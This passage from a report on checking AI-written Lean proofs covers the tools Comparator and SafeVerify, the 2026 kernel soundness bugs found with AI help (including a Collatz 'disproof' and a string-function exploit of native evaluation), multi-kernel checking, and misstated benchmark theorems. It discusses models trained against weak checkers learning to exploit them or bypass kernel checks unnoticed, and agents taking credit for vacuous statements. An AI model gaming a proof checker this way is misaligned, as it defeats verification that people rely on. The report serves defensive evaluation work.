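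### Proofs that never had a challenge file

A benchmark has a trusted statement before anyone attempts a proof, but most machine-written mathematics does not. Xena describes OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which include some Lean code. A month later, nobody had systematically run the tests that the post recommends for AI-generated code. Anyone who wants to check such a paper with Comparator first needs a trusted challenge file.

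Rute had expected this problem. He hoped for a tool that would extract the statement and its definitions from a large AI-generated proof into a short file for a person to read. Böving called this an easy trap, because the trusted file would come from the untrusted source. The risk seems manageable if a person reads every definition in the extracted file, but they might be tempted to skim a file that looks right.

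Rute also suggested a safer method for theorems that are easy to state. Someone writes the formal statement without using the AI's code, then derives it from the AI's theorem. If the AI used a wrong definition, the derivation should fail. lean-eval works the same way, except that its trusted statement is written before the proof.

### Lighter checks

Lean users also have several simpler tools. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. lean4checker runs the contents of compiled files through the kernel again. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, SafeVerify started from lean4checker's code and adds a comparison with a trusted file.

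| Check | Compares the statement with a trusted copy | Checks axioms | Runs the kernel again | Isolates the submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling without errors | No | No | No | No |
| `#print axioms` | No | Yes | No | No |
| lean4checker | No | No | Yes | No |
| SafeVerify | Yes | Yes | Yes, except on imported files | No |
| Comparator | Yes | Yes | Yes, with several kernels if required | Yes |

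The first two rows are usually enough for checking one's own work, because they catch unfinished proofs and forgotten assumptions, the mistakes honest authors make. But `#print axioms` runs in the same process as the rest of the file, so its output is less reliable when the file is untrusted. Rute mentioned a bug that allowed the command to report no axioms for a theorem that used some.

lean4checker runs Lean's kernel again to catch theorems that entered Lean's records without a proper check, whether through a bug or on purpose. The manual recommends running it automatically on every change to a project. However, lean4checker doesn't compare the theorem with the statement the submission was given, so it would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

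SafeVerify is the tool most similar to Comparator. It runs two compiled files, a trusted file and the submission, through the kernel, and requires each declaration in the trusted file to have a counterpart in the submission with the same name, kind and type. Finished definitions must also have the same content. The submission may use only the three standard axioms. PutnamBench's maintainers have used SafeVerify to verify some entries on their leaderboard. It has versions for several older Lean releases, so it is useful for rechecking published proofs.

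SafeVerify's main limitation is that it starts from compiled files, so someone has to compile the submission first, and SafeVerify does nothing to contain the code that runs during compilation. It also trusts any files that the submission imports, so a proof spread over several files needs extra care. Comparator handles both problems but is harder to set up. When Hanson tried it in January 2026, it failed until he found versions of Lean, Comparator and the export program that worked together. Lean now comes packaged with the other two, which removes most of that difficulty.

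### A certain judge or a fast one

When Böving described Comparator in October 2025, several researchers asked for something faster, mainly for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many proofs and training strengthens whatever led to accepted ones. Jannis Limperg pointed out that the expensive processors that run the model sit idle while the checker works through each batch. He wanted an option to trust a compiled copy of Mathlib and keep it loaded between checks.

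Böving reported that checking one recent proof of an Erdős problem took 20 seconds on one core of a 16-core desktop processor, including rechecking Mathlib's proofs in the kernel. Kevin Buzzard, who had feared it would take an hour, found this acceptable for a final verdict. Böving guessed that each check during training would need to take a second or less.

More computers solve only part of this problem. If one round of training produces 1,000 proofs that compile, checking them at 20 seconds each takes about five and a half hours on one core. With 1,000 cores, all the checks can run at once, but the round still has to wait 20 seconds. Rute noted that the average delay per attempt is shorter when most attempts fail to compile, because those need no further check.

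Rute was more worried about what models would learn if researchers used a weak checker because the strict one was too slow. If the checker accepts some wrong proofs, training rewards the model for producing them. Rute's example was a model that finds a way to bypass the kernel check, which nobody would notice if it happened rarely enough.

Böving saw that the check could be faster if the tool treated theorems from a trusted library as permitted axioms and skipped their proofs, although it would still have to compare definitions. He didn't want this in the official tool because a claim that a proof had passed Comparator could then mean two different things. Limperg replied that clear documentation and a secure default would be enough, and that without an official fast mode, others would have to duplicate the code elsewhere. Niels Voss asked that any fast version at least have a different name,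 so that a flaw in it would not damage trust in the strict one.

Developers now use separate tools for the two jobs. Böving has kept Comparator strict, with almost no options. Axiom Math offers Comparator as a slower and more thorough alternative to its own quick check, according to *comparator*, a page in the documentation for its online proof tools. Rute had recommended a similar division, with the strict tool used for final benchmark results and any proof that matters.

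The strict tool is fast enough for benchmarks. At 20 seconds each, checking all 3,069 AutoformBench runs would take about 17 hours on a single core, which would cost almost nothing compared with running the agents. Large solutions would take longer to compile, but not enough to make the tool impractical.

A strict final check stops invalid proofs from counting towards the score, but it does not undo what the model learnt in training. A model that has learnt to exploit a weak checker may keep trying the same tricks, and Comparator will record these as failures without distinguishing them from failed attempts at a valid proof. Developers could run Comparator during training on a random sample of the proofs that the fast checker accepts. This would catch common tricks quickly but could easily miss rare ones. If one accepted proof in 10,000 is wrong, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of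 including a wrong proof.

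## How far the proof checker itself can be trusted

Comparator can confirm that a submission addresses the right statement, but it relies on a kernel to confirm that the proof is valid. A proof checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. People usually show that a checker is unsound by getting it to accept a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a proposition that has no proof. Every statement follows from `False`, so anyone with such a proof can add one line to prove any other statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem and its negation.

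### The logic and the program

A checker can be unsound because its rules are contradictory or because the program applies them wrongly. There is good reason to trust Lean's rules. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro had already shown that they are consistent exactly when ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent with the existence of infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals, which are sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) goes further, proving that a statement about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in this extended set theory. Fermat's Last Theorem is such a statement, so trusting Lean's rules on it means trusting an extension of ZFC that most set theorists regard as safe.

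The bugs of 2026 were all in the software, and their consequences depended on which part they were in. A bug in the kernel can let Lean accept a false theorem, but a bug in a tactic cannot. The official kernel also depends on Lean's runtime, which manages memory for compiled Lean programs, and on GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. A fault in either can make a correctly written kernel give a wrong answer. Bugs in Lean's compiler matter only for proofs that use native evaluation, as `native_decide` does.

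### The bugs of 2026

According to Breitner, people found very few soundness bugs in Lean for many years, until AI models became good at looking for them. On 22 July the developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel had accepted certain definitions that referred to a variable nobody had introduced. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit this, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) points out that such a program already had more direct ways to cheat. Comparator was safe because it never runs submitted code in the same process as the kernel.

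Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The Lean file contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it.

De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces this to how the kernel handles nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its elements. It is nested if its own definition uses it inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles such a definition by generating an auxiliary type. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its parts used, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it.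 An invalid expression there could lead to a proof of `False`.

Lean normally checks this position before passing the definition to the kernel, so a file can trigger the bug only by running its own program to send the definition directly to the kernel. But the invalid definition remains after export, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the exploit also worked against Comparator. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers wrote a fix within an hour and released it the same day.

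The search for bugs continued in August. The Lean Language Reference's notes for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel, some of which only add extra checks. Two of the bugs, the Collatz one and another in how the kernel recognised propositions, affected Comparator. Version 4.33.1 followed on 21 August and fixed two more kernel bugs and a memory fault in the runtime. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had used the company's internal models, reported all three. The memory fault could be triggered only on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory. The release also required a newer version of GMP, because older ones could produce wrong results in rare cases.

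In September the security company Trail of Bits published *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Lean accepted the proof because of a bug in a function that extracts part of a string, not because of a fault in the kernel. When asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. The proof evaluated the function both ways and concluded that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved.

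This trick needs native evaluation, which shows up in the proof's axiom list, so FormalQualBench's checker would reject the proof. ProofBench's grader could have accepted it while running an affected version of Lean.

People working with AI also found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, an older system, formerly called Coq, whose logic resembles Lean's. The number is weak evidence of which system is safer, since it depends on how hard people looked. Both kernels have to implement complicated rules for inductive types. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on Machine Logic, the blog of Isabelle's original developer, Lawrence Paulson, criticises this design. The alternative is to keep only a few basic rules in the kernel and derive everything else from them, so that a mistake in the code for inductive types cannot produce a false theorem. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle, also a proof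 assistant, has had soundness bugs too.

### Checking with several kernels

Lean's main defence is to have other programs repeat the kernel's work. Because exported proofs are plain data, anyone can write a checker for them in any language, without using Lean's code. The best-known is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Another, Carneiro's lean4lean, is written in Lean and is meant to come with a proof of its own correctness, but that proof is still unfinished.

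The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that tests such checkers, 36 of them by Breitner's count in December. Some are experiments written in languages such as COBOL and TeX. The site gives each checker 97 invalid proofs, about 150 valid ones, and some corner cases where either answer is acceptable. It ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject, and then by speed. The current official kernel and nanoda both reject all 97 invalid proofs, while several experimental checkers still accept at least one.

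A perfect result doesn't show that a checker is sound, because many of the tests come from bugs that people have already found. But the tests show that different kernels can make different mistakes. For example, the Arena's test *nat-rec-rules* declares the natural numbers with a wrong rule for recursion. Nanoda used built-in arithmetic for specific numbers and the wrong rule for everything else, and the two contradicted each other, which allowed a proof of `False`. Nanoda accepted the test until its developer fixed the bug. The official kernel rejects it, even in the older version 4.28.0.

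Running a second kernel also adds little computing time. In the Arena's measurements, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib, and nanoda takes another 16. Lean-eval requires both kernels, but the second is optional in other uses of Comparator. The sample configuration in Lean's README switches it off, so many earlier checks probably used only one.

### Whether two kernels fail independently

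A second kernel helps because an invalid proof would have to get past both. If each kernel had an exploitable bug on one day in ten, and the bugs were unrelated, both would have one on only one day in a hundred. Even on those days, cheating would require a single proof that exploits both bugs, which sounds much harder than exploiting one.

The Collatz disproof did this, and it also passed a week-old version of nanoda. Nanoda did check the position that the official kernel skipped, but because of an unrelated bug, it did not verify the structure's name when an expression extracted a field from a structure. Since the official kernel skipped that position, the proof could put anything there, including an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted. A proof can therefore easily exploit a missing check in one kernel together with almost any bug in another.

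The nanoda bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported, was fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. De Moura concludes that checking proofs with independent kernels still works, because the exploit required two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both checkers. That seems right for July, but the August bugs are harder to square with it, because one of them made nanoda accept an invalid proof and no second bug was reported.

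That bug concerned the rule against extracting data from proofs. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so without the rule one could store 0 in one proof and 1 in another, and conclude that 0 = 1. The kernel enforced the rule by testing whether something was a proposition, but the test returned "no" in some cases where it should have rejected the expression. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reports that nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof, so separate authors working from the same rules can evidently overlook the same case.

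| Fault affecting the official kernel | Fixed in | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked position in nested types (Collatz) | 4.32.2 | Did not have this bug, but a second bug in older versions let the proof through | Had the same bug |
| Answers that depended on earlier questions | 4.33.1 | Rejected both known exploits | Not reported |
| Faulty test for propositions | 4.33.1 | Accepted the false proof | Believed unaffected |
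| Memory corruption in the runtime | 4.33.1 | Unaffected | Uses the same runtime |

Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel. So in late July, someone who ran all three kernels with a slightly old version of nanoda might still have accepted the disproof. With current versions, at least one of the alternatives would probably have caught each fault in the table. Running several kernels makes an exploit much harder, but we can't calculate the combined risk by multiplying their failure rates, because kernels can share bugs.

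Paulson is more sceptical of independent checkers. He wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and he compared using them to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. Three weeks later nanoda rejected two exploits that the official kernel accepted, which weakens his objection. But the people behind those exploits were looking for bugs and reported them, so neither was a false proof that someone had believed until a second kernel rejected it.

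Lean's developers have since turned to kernels that are proved correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Anthropic's Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False` if that set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof. The official kernel checked the consistency proof, which is somewhat circular, but a bug in that kernel would matter only if the consistency proof happened to rely on it.

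The compiler and runtime could still make con-leche give wrong results, because the theorem covers its code but not the machine instructions that run. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, as con-ron, with a proof that the translation follows the same algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler is unlikely to also occur in Rust's, so using both checkers protects against most of the faults the theorem doesn't cover. Since version 4.35.0, the command `lake check --paranoid` has run both, along with nanoda, lean4lean, the official kernel, and a copy of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption.

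### Which benchmark scores are exposed

VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every Lean 4 release before 4.32.2 as affected by the July bug. All benchmark results from before 28 July 2026 therefore relied on affected releases, including the first FormalProofBench scores and the earliest lean-eval solutions. The August bugs extend the affected period by a few weeks.

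Pinning a benchmark to one Lean version can leave it exposed to kernel bugs for longer. FormalQualBench is pinned to version 4.28.0, which also ties it to an old kernel. The organisers could keep the old Mathlib for the statements and proofs, and check the exported result with a current kernel. Epoch AI describes ProofBench scores as reflecting "fully verified formal correctness", which is a little too strong because the grader also accepts native evaluation.

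Scores from an exposed benchmark may still be correct. According to the Lean Language Reference's notes for version 4.34.0, the three faults that Selsam reported require deliberately constructed input, and the Collatz bug also requires a program that bypasses Lean's normal checks. An agent that writes ordinary tactic proofs will not trigger them by accident. It would have to find a bug that experts had missed and use it instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being asked.

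*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, which records a charity wager, gives a reason to expect that this will change. Max, one of the bettors, argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and that it would be silly to expect Lean to be an exception. Max adds that OpenAI's models may not have found all their bugs on purpose, though the release notes attribute the bugs to adversarial testing, which suggests that the models were looking for them. The general argument is still credible, and it matches Rute's worry about training against a weak checker.

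Anyone who has kept the proofs can settle the question by compiling each one in isolation with its original version of Lean, exporting it, and running current kernels on the export. Current kernels are needed because the old one would repeat the same mistake. According to LeanEval's *Submit* page, the service archives the exact source of every submission, even rejected ones, and each result records the version used. Outsiders cannot recheck ProofBench's proofs because its problems are private.

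Rechecking works on very large proofs. After Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, several groups rechecked it. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) cites Rubinstein's report that Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 modules on a second pass and that nanoda checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no type errors. Con-leche, then a few months old, also checked the proof.

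Checking a proof with more kernels does not reveal that the theorem is misstated. If a statement is vacuous, meaning that its hypotheses can never all hold, a proof of it is valid and every sound checker will accept it. An honest agent can benefit from the mistake without noticing, since a vacuous statement is usually easier to prove than the intended one. By contrast, a proof that relies on a kernel bug fails when someone checks it with a corrected kernel, and that check requires no understanding of the mathematics.

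Misstatements are far more common than kernel bugs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports 399 proven defects in the statements of released Lean benchmarks, found with automatic checks. No benchmark score is known to have depended on a kernel bug.

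## Whether the formal statement says what the theorem says

Neither Comparator nor a kernel can check that a formal statement matches the intended theorem, because that theorem is written only in ordinary mathematical language. Liehr and colleagues warn mathematicians that a Lean certificate shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and that authors must still check that the compiled theorem is the one they intended.

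### What fidelity requires

A formal statement has specification fidelity if, given all the definitions it depends on, it means the same as the informal theorem. A mathematician who unfolds those definitions down to notions whose meaning is clear should find the same claim about the same objects under the same assumptions.

A theorem can have more than one faithful formal statement. An exercise in Walter Rudin's analysis textbook concerns perfect sets, which are closed sets without isolated points. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, the first version of ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate exercises, described a perfect set as a closed set equal to its set of cluster points. A later version used Mathlib's definition. Both are faithful, although their equivalence has to be proved in Lean.

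Logical equivalence to the intended theorem is not enough to show that a formal statement says the same thing. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2, because both are provable and so each implies the other. An equivalence is evidence that two statements say the same thing only if it can be proved by unfolding definitions and taking a few routine steps, without proving the theorem itself.

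Whether a Lean statement is faithful to the intended theorem is a separate question from whether it compiles, is true or can be proved. An unfaithful statement can still compile and be true. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's public collection of research problems stated in Lean, which included the Jacobian conjecture before anyone knew the answer. A counterexample appeared in 2026, and a formal proof confirmed that it refuted the statement in the collection, which was faithful even though it was false. The continuum hypothesis is also easy to state faithfully in Lean, but Lean's axioms neither prove nor refute it.

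The printed theorem is not always the intended one. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, wrote Lean statements for the main results of 50 Annals papers. An AI audit found that 7 of the papers omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. For example, a theorem about the Galois groups of random polynomials of degree n fails for n = 2, so the Lean version requires n ≥ 3. A literal translation of such a theorem would be useless as a benchmark item because it could not be proved. Browning and colleagues corrected the statements to match what the authors presumably meant, and asked them when this was unclear.

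Whether a formal statement is faithful also depends on which theorem it is supposed to match. Of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code in October 2026, there are about 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture in commutative algebra, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves the conjecture. The formal statement may well match the corollary, but a reader who assumes it states the conjecture will be wrong about what Lean has checked.

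### Five kinds of fault

The table shows five ways to misstate the theorem that between any two different real numbers there is a third. In Lean, ∃ means "there is" and ∧ means "and".

| Kind | Formal statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | `∀ x y : ℝ, x < y → ∃ z : ℝ, x < z ∧ z < y` | If x is less than y, some real number lies strictly between them |
| False | `∀ x y : ℝ, ∃ z : ℝ, x < z ∧ z < y` | For any x and y, some number is above x and below y. This fails for x = y = 0 |
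| Vacuous | `∀ x y : ℝ, x < y → y < x → ∃ z : ℝ, x < z ∧ z < y` | If x is less than y and y is also less than x, some number lies between them. No x and y meet both conditions |
| Weaker than intended | `∀ x y : ℝ, x < y → ∃ z : ℝ, x ≤ z ∧ z ≤ y` | Some number lies between x and y or equals one of them. Taking z = x is enough |
| Stronger than intended | `∀ x y : ℝ, x < y → ∃ z : ℚ, x < z ∧ z < y` | Some rational number lies between any two different real numbers |
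| About a different object | `∀ x y : ℚ, x < y → ∃ z : ℚ, x < z ∧ z < y` | Between any two different rational numbers there is a third |

All six statements compile, and each fault comes from changing only a few characters. The kinds of fault overlap, since a vacuous statement is an extreme case of a weak one, and a false statement is logically stronger than any true theorem. They are still worth separating because they affect an agent differently. No agent can prove the false statement. The vacuous and weak ones are easier to prove than the theorem, so an agent can get credit for too little. The stronger one may be harder, but a proof of it also proves the intended theorem. A statement about a different object can be easier, harder or impossible to prove.

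Vacuous statements often arise from a condition that looks harmless. In an early version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, a statement specified N as the smallest period of a sequence W by requiring that no smaller number be a period. But 0 always counts as a period in Mathlib, since shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged. No sequence could meet the condition, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports that the statement could be proved trivially from the contradiction.

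A misplaced quantifier can make the formal statement of a famous problem trivial. The Navier–Stokes problem is to determine whether the equations of fluid flow have smooth solutions for every smooth starting flow, or whether some flow breaks down. In March 2025, Kim Morrison told Robert Joseph on the Lean community's Zulip chat that there seemed to be problems with a Lean version in which a given `problem` has either a smooth solution or a breakdown. `problem` already contained the initial data, so the statement was about one fixed starting flow. A smooth solution for that flow either exists or does not, so a statement of this form can be true by pure logic.

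An item that asks for an answer is also easy to weaken. Suppose it asks which natural numbers have a property P, and the solver has to supply a set and prove that it is the right one. The README for *Formal Conjectures* notes that the solver can supply "the set of numbers with property P". Lean will accept this, so somebody has to judge whether it answers the question.

A formal statement can omit one of a theorem's hypotheses and still be true. One ProofNet exercise takes a linear map on a finite-dimensional space V and asks for a subspace U of V that meets the map's kernel only in 0 and whose image under the map is the map's full range. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* lists this as an error on the grounds that the result needs the assumption. The result holds without it, so the Lean statement is true and stronger than the exercise. By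 the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and any complement of the kernel can serve as U.

### Fermat's Last Theorem with zeros

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind Xena, uses a misstated Fermat's Last Theorem to show how little it takes to go wrong. Written as a benchmark item, it would look like this:

```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : 3 ≤ n) :
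    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by sorry
```

Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so a = b = c = 0 refutes this statement. Excluding only that case is not enough, because when a = 0, any equal b and c also refute it. For example, 0³ + 5³ = 5³. Adding the hypotheses `a ≠ 0` and `b ≠ 0` fixes the statement. Adding `c ≠ 0` is optional, since a sum of two positive numbers is never 0.

The same item can be misstated in other ways. If it says `3 < n` instead of `3 ≤ n`, it leaves out cubes and is weaker than the theorem. If it uses real numbers instead of natural numbers, it is false even if a, b and c must all be positive, because 1³ + 1³ is the cube of the cube root of 2. Buzzard notes that any mathematician who can read Lean would notice the missing condition in his two lines. Errors are harder to notice when the statement uses operations and definitions without showing how they behave in unusual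 cases.

### Default values

Every function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type. Division takes any two real numbers, so Mathlib has to assign a value to 1/0, and it assigns 0. This is convenient, because the rule (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c then holds for every c and nobody has to prove first that c is not 0. *ProofVMM* (2026), a scheme for auditing Lean proofs, lists such default values among the errors that its audit turned up, since they can change a statement's meaning without causing a compiler error. These are some common ones:

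| Expression | Value in Lean | In ordinary mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| 2 − 3, as natural numbers | 0 | −1 |
| √(−1), as a real number | 0 | Not a real number |
| log 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Greatest lower bound of the empty set of real numbers | 0 | Undefined, or infinity |
| `Nat.card` (number of elements) of an infinite set | 0 | Infinite |

A default value can make a statement false. In Lean, x/x = 1 fails for x = 0, and a − b + b = a fails for the natural numbers a = 2 and b = 3, because 2 − 3 is 0. A default value can also make a statement true when it should be false. For example, the statement that some real number has the reciprocal 0 is true in Lean, because the reciprocal of 0 is defined as 0.

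A default value can change the meaning of a formal statement only when an operation can receive an input outside its normal domain. A reader has to check whether each denominator can be 0 and whether each counted set can be infinite. Infinite sets are easy to overlook because a count that defaults to 0 looks like an ordinary number. If the theorem gives an upper bound on the size of a set, and the set is infinite, the formal statement reduces to "0 is at most the bound", which is nearly always true.

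### The count in Wilkie's conjecture

Wilkie's conjecture is a good test case because it is an upper bound on a count and Axiom Prover has solved it on the lean-eval leaderboard. Binyamini, Novikov and Zack proved it in *Wilkie's conjecture for Pfaffian structures* (2022). The conjecture is about sets X in n-dimensional space defined by formulas that use polynomials and the exponential function. After removing from X every connected piece of curve or surface that polynomial equations and inequalities alone could describe, one counts the remaining points that have degree at most g and whose coordinates are algebraic numbers of height at most H. The degree of a point measures how large a number field its coordinates generate, and the height of a fraction p/q in lowest terms is the larger of |p| and |q|. The conjecture is that this count is at most a polynomial in g and log H.

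The curve y = 2ˣ is an example of counting rational points of height at most H. Its points with rational coordinates are (k, 2ᵏ) for whole numbers k, and the height of 2ᵏ is 2 to the power |k|. For H = 8 there are seven points, those with k from −3 to 3. In general there are about 2 log₂ H + 1, so the number grows like log H.

The central line of the Lean statement is

```lean
Nat.card (degreeHeightLE X.trans g H) ≤
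  f.eval ![g, Real.log H]
```

Here `X.trans` is what remains of X after the removal, `degreeHeightLE` selects the points with degree at most g and height at most H, and f is a polynomial in two variables. The statement is that for every X there is an f such that the inequality holds for all natural numbers g and H. If the set on the left were infinite, `Nat.card` would return 0 and the inequality would hold trivially.

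With the definition in the paper, the set is always finite, by Northcott's theorem. For g = 1, the coordinates are fractions p/q with |p| and |q| at most H, and there are only finitely many of those. For larger g, each coordinate is a root of a polynomial of degree at most g with whole-number coefficients, and the height bound keeps each coefficient at most (2H)ᵍ in absolute value. There are finitely many such polynomials, each with at most g roots, and each point has n coordinates, so there are finitely many points. The default value therefore does no harm, provided that `degreeHeightLE` bounds both the degree and the height, as its name suggests.

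Bounds on both height and degree are necessary. The numbers √2, ∛2, ⁴√2 and so on all have height at most 2, so without the degree bound there would be infinitely many possible coordinates. Any X whose remaining part contained infinitely many such points would then get the count 0.

The statement contains a second default value, because H can be 0 and Lean sets log 0 to 0. Heights are at least 1, so when H = 0 there are no points to count and the inequality only requires f to be nonnegative. The paper's polynomials have positive coefficients, so they meet this requirement.

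Another statement from the same set, in Lean's *Enumerating number fields*, bounds the number of number fields of degree n and discriminant at most H, again using `Nat.card`. Hermite proved that only finitely many number fields have a discriminant of absolute value at most H. But infinitely many number fields of each degree above 1 have a negative discriminant. If the Lean definition bounded the discriminant itself instead of its absolute value, the set would be infinite, `Nat.card` would return 0 and the theorem would be trivial. The comment above the statement only has "discriminant ≤ H", so a reader has to open the definition to check whether it uses the absolute value.

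### Every definition underneath

Whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem depends on all the definitions it uses, directly or indirectly. Two corrections in Formal Conjectures show that an error can be in one of these definitions, in a line that looks routine.

In one case, a contributor defined polynomials with odd coefficients by requiring the i-th coefficient to be odd for every natural number i. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every natural number, and those beyond its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so every theorem about such polynomials was vacuous, however carefully it was worded.

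The other error was in the definition of groups of polynomial growth. In these groups, the number of elements that are products of at most n generators is at most C·nᵈ, for some constants C and d. The faulty definition required this for every n, including 0. For n = 0 there is one such element, the identity, but C·0ᵈ is 0 unless d = 0. This forced d to be 0, so the group had at most C elements and was finite. Gromov proved that every group of polynomial growth has a nilpotent subgroup of finite index. Under the faulty definition, his theorem would cover only finite groups, where it is trivial because the subgroup containing just the identity is nilpotent and has finite index. Requiring the bound only for n > 0 fixes the definition.

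Mathlib's reviewers have checked its definitions, and thousands of theorems use them, so a reader has little else to check when a statement needs only Mathlib. But research mathematics often needs more. Axiom Math's system proved a statement of the classification of finite simple groups that is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and imports over 250,000 lines of its code. Buzzard counts about 5,600 of those lines as crucial because they contain the definitions that determine the statement's meaning, including those of most of the 26 sporadic groups. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture proposed for Formal Conjectures relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, whereas the median AutoformBench task that GPT-6 Astra solved had 22 lines.

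Even a small error rate matters when a statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions. Suppose each block of 100 lines has a 1% chance of containing a fault that changes the theorem. If the blocks are independent, the chance of no such fault is 0.99⁵⁶, or about 57%, for 5,600 lines, and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, for 10,000 lines. The 1% is invented, and real faults are not independent, but someone who vouches for such a statement without reading the definitions is relying on a very low error rate.

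### What a successful proof rules out

Buzzard adds that the proof in Axiom's code is by far the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly. A proof does rule out some faults in a statement, although this reasoning sounds circular.

If the kernel is sound, a false statement has no proof, so a successful proof rules out every error that makes the statement false, including the one in the misstated Fermat theorem. The statement may still be vacuous, weaker than the intended theorem, or true of a different object, because such statements can have valid proofs.

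The classification theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. Most of the likely mistakes in formalizing it would make the formal statement claim too much. For example, if the definition of one sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real one would normally be missing from the list, and the statement would be false. One would expect such errors with 26 intricate definitions, but the proof rules them out. The proof could still go through if the list were too long, for example because a definition was so loose that unintended groups also satisfied it, or if the definition of "simple" were so strict that it left some simple groups out of the theorem.

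A proof is much weaker evidence that the formal statement is right when the theorem is an upper bound, like Wilkie's conjecture. If the Lean definitions counted too few points, or counted an infinite set as having 0 points, the bound would be easier to prove, and the proof would seem to confirm the definitions. Browning and colleagues report that formal proofs now exist for 40 of the 50 *Annals* statements. These proofs show that the 40 statements are true, but the reader still has to check that they are not too weak. The Hodge conjecture has no proof, so there is no evidence of this kind for its 10,000 lines of Lean.

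### How many statements are wrong

The older benchmarks contained many errors. miniF2F has 488 competition problems, each stated in English and in Lean. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found 16 whose formal statements were unprovable, for reasons such as a missing bracket or the wrong Mathlib function. They also found that the English and Lean versions disagreed for more than half the problems, and they corrected over 300 Lean statements. The Lean version was often simpler than the original problem because it left out part of the question, added a helpful assumption or gave away the answer.

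Seed-Prover proved 243 of the 244 statements in the test half of miniF2F. At most one of the statements it attempted could therefore have been unprovable, so it probably used a corrected version. At least five versions of miniF2F are in wide use, and papers often don't specify which one they used. A difference of a few points between two papers' scores may come from the version.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* ran automatic checks on five benchmarks and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, but most of these are only places where a default value might matter. The defects with a formal proof are fewer and more reliable:

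| Benchmark | Statements | Warnings | Proven defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet, corrected by hand | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

ProverBench's total number of findings is misleading because 199 of them concern the use of axioms rather than the meaning of a statement. About 2.5% of the statements in FormalMATH have proven defects. These figures are lower limits, since the checks can find a counterexample or a contradiction among the hypotheses but cannot detect that a statement omits part of the question. The hand-corrected ProofNet still contained a statement with a counterexample.

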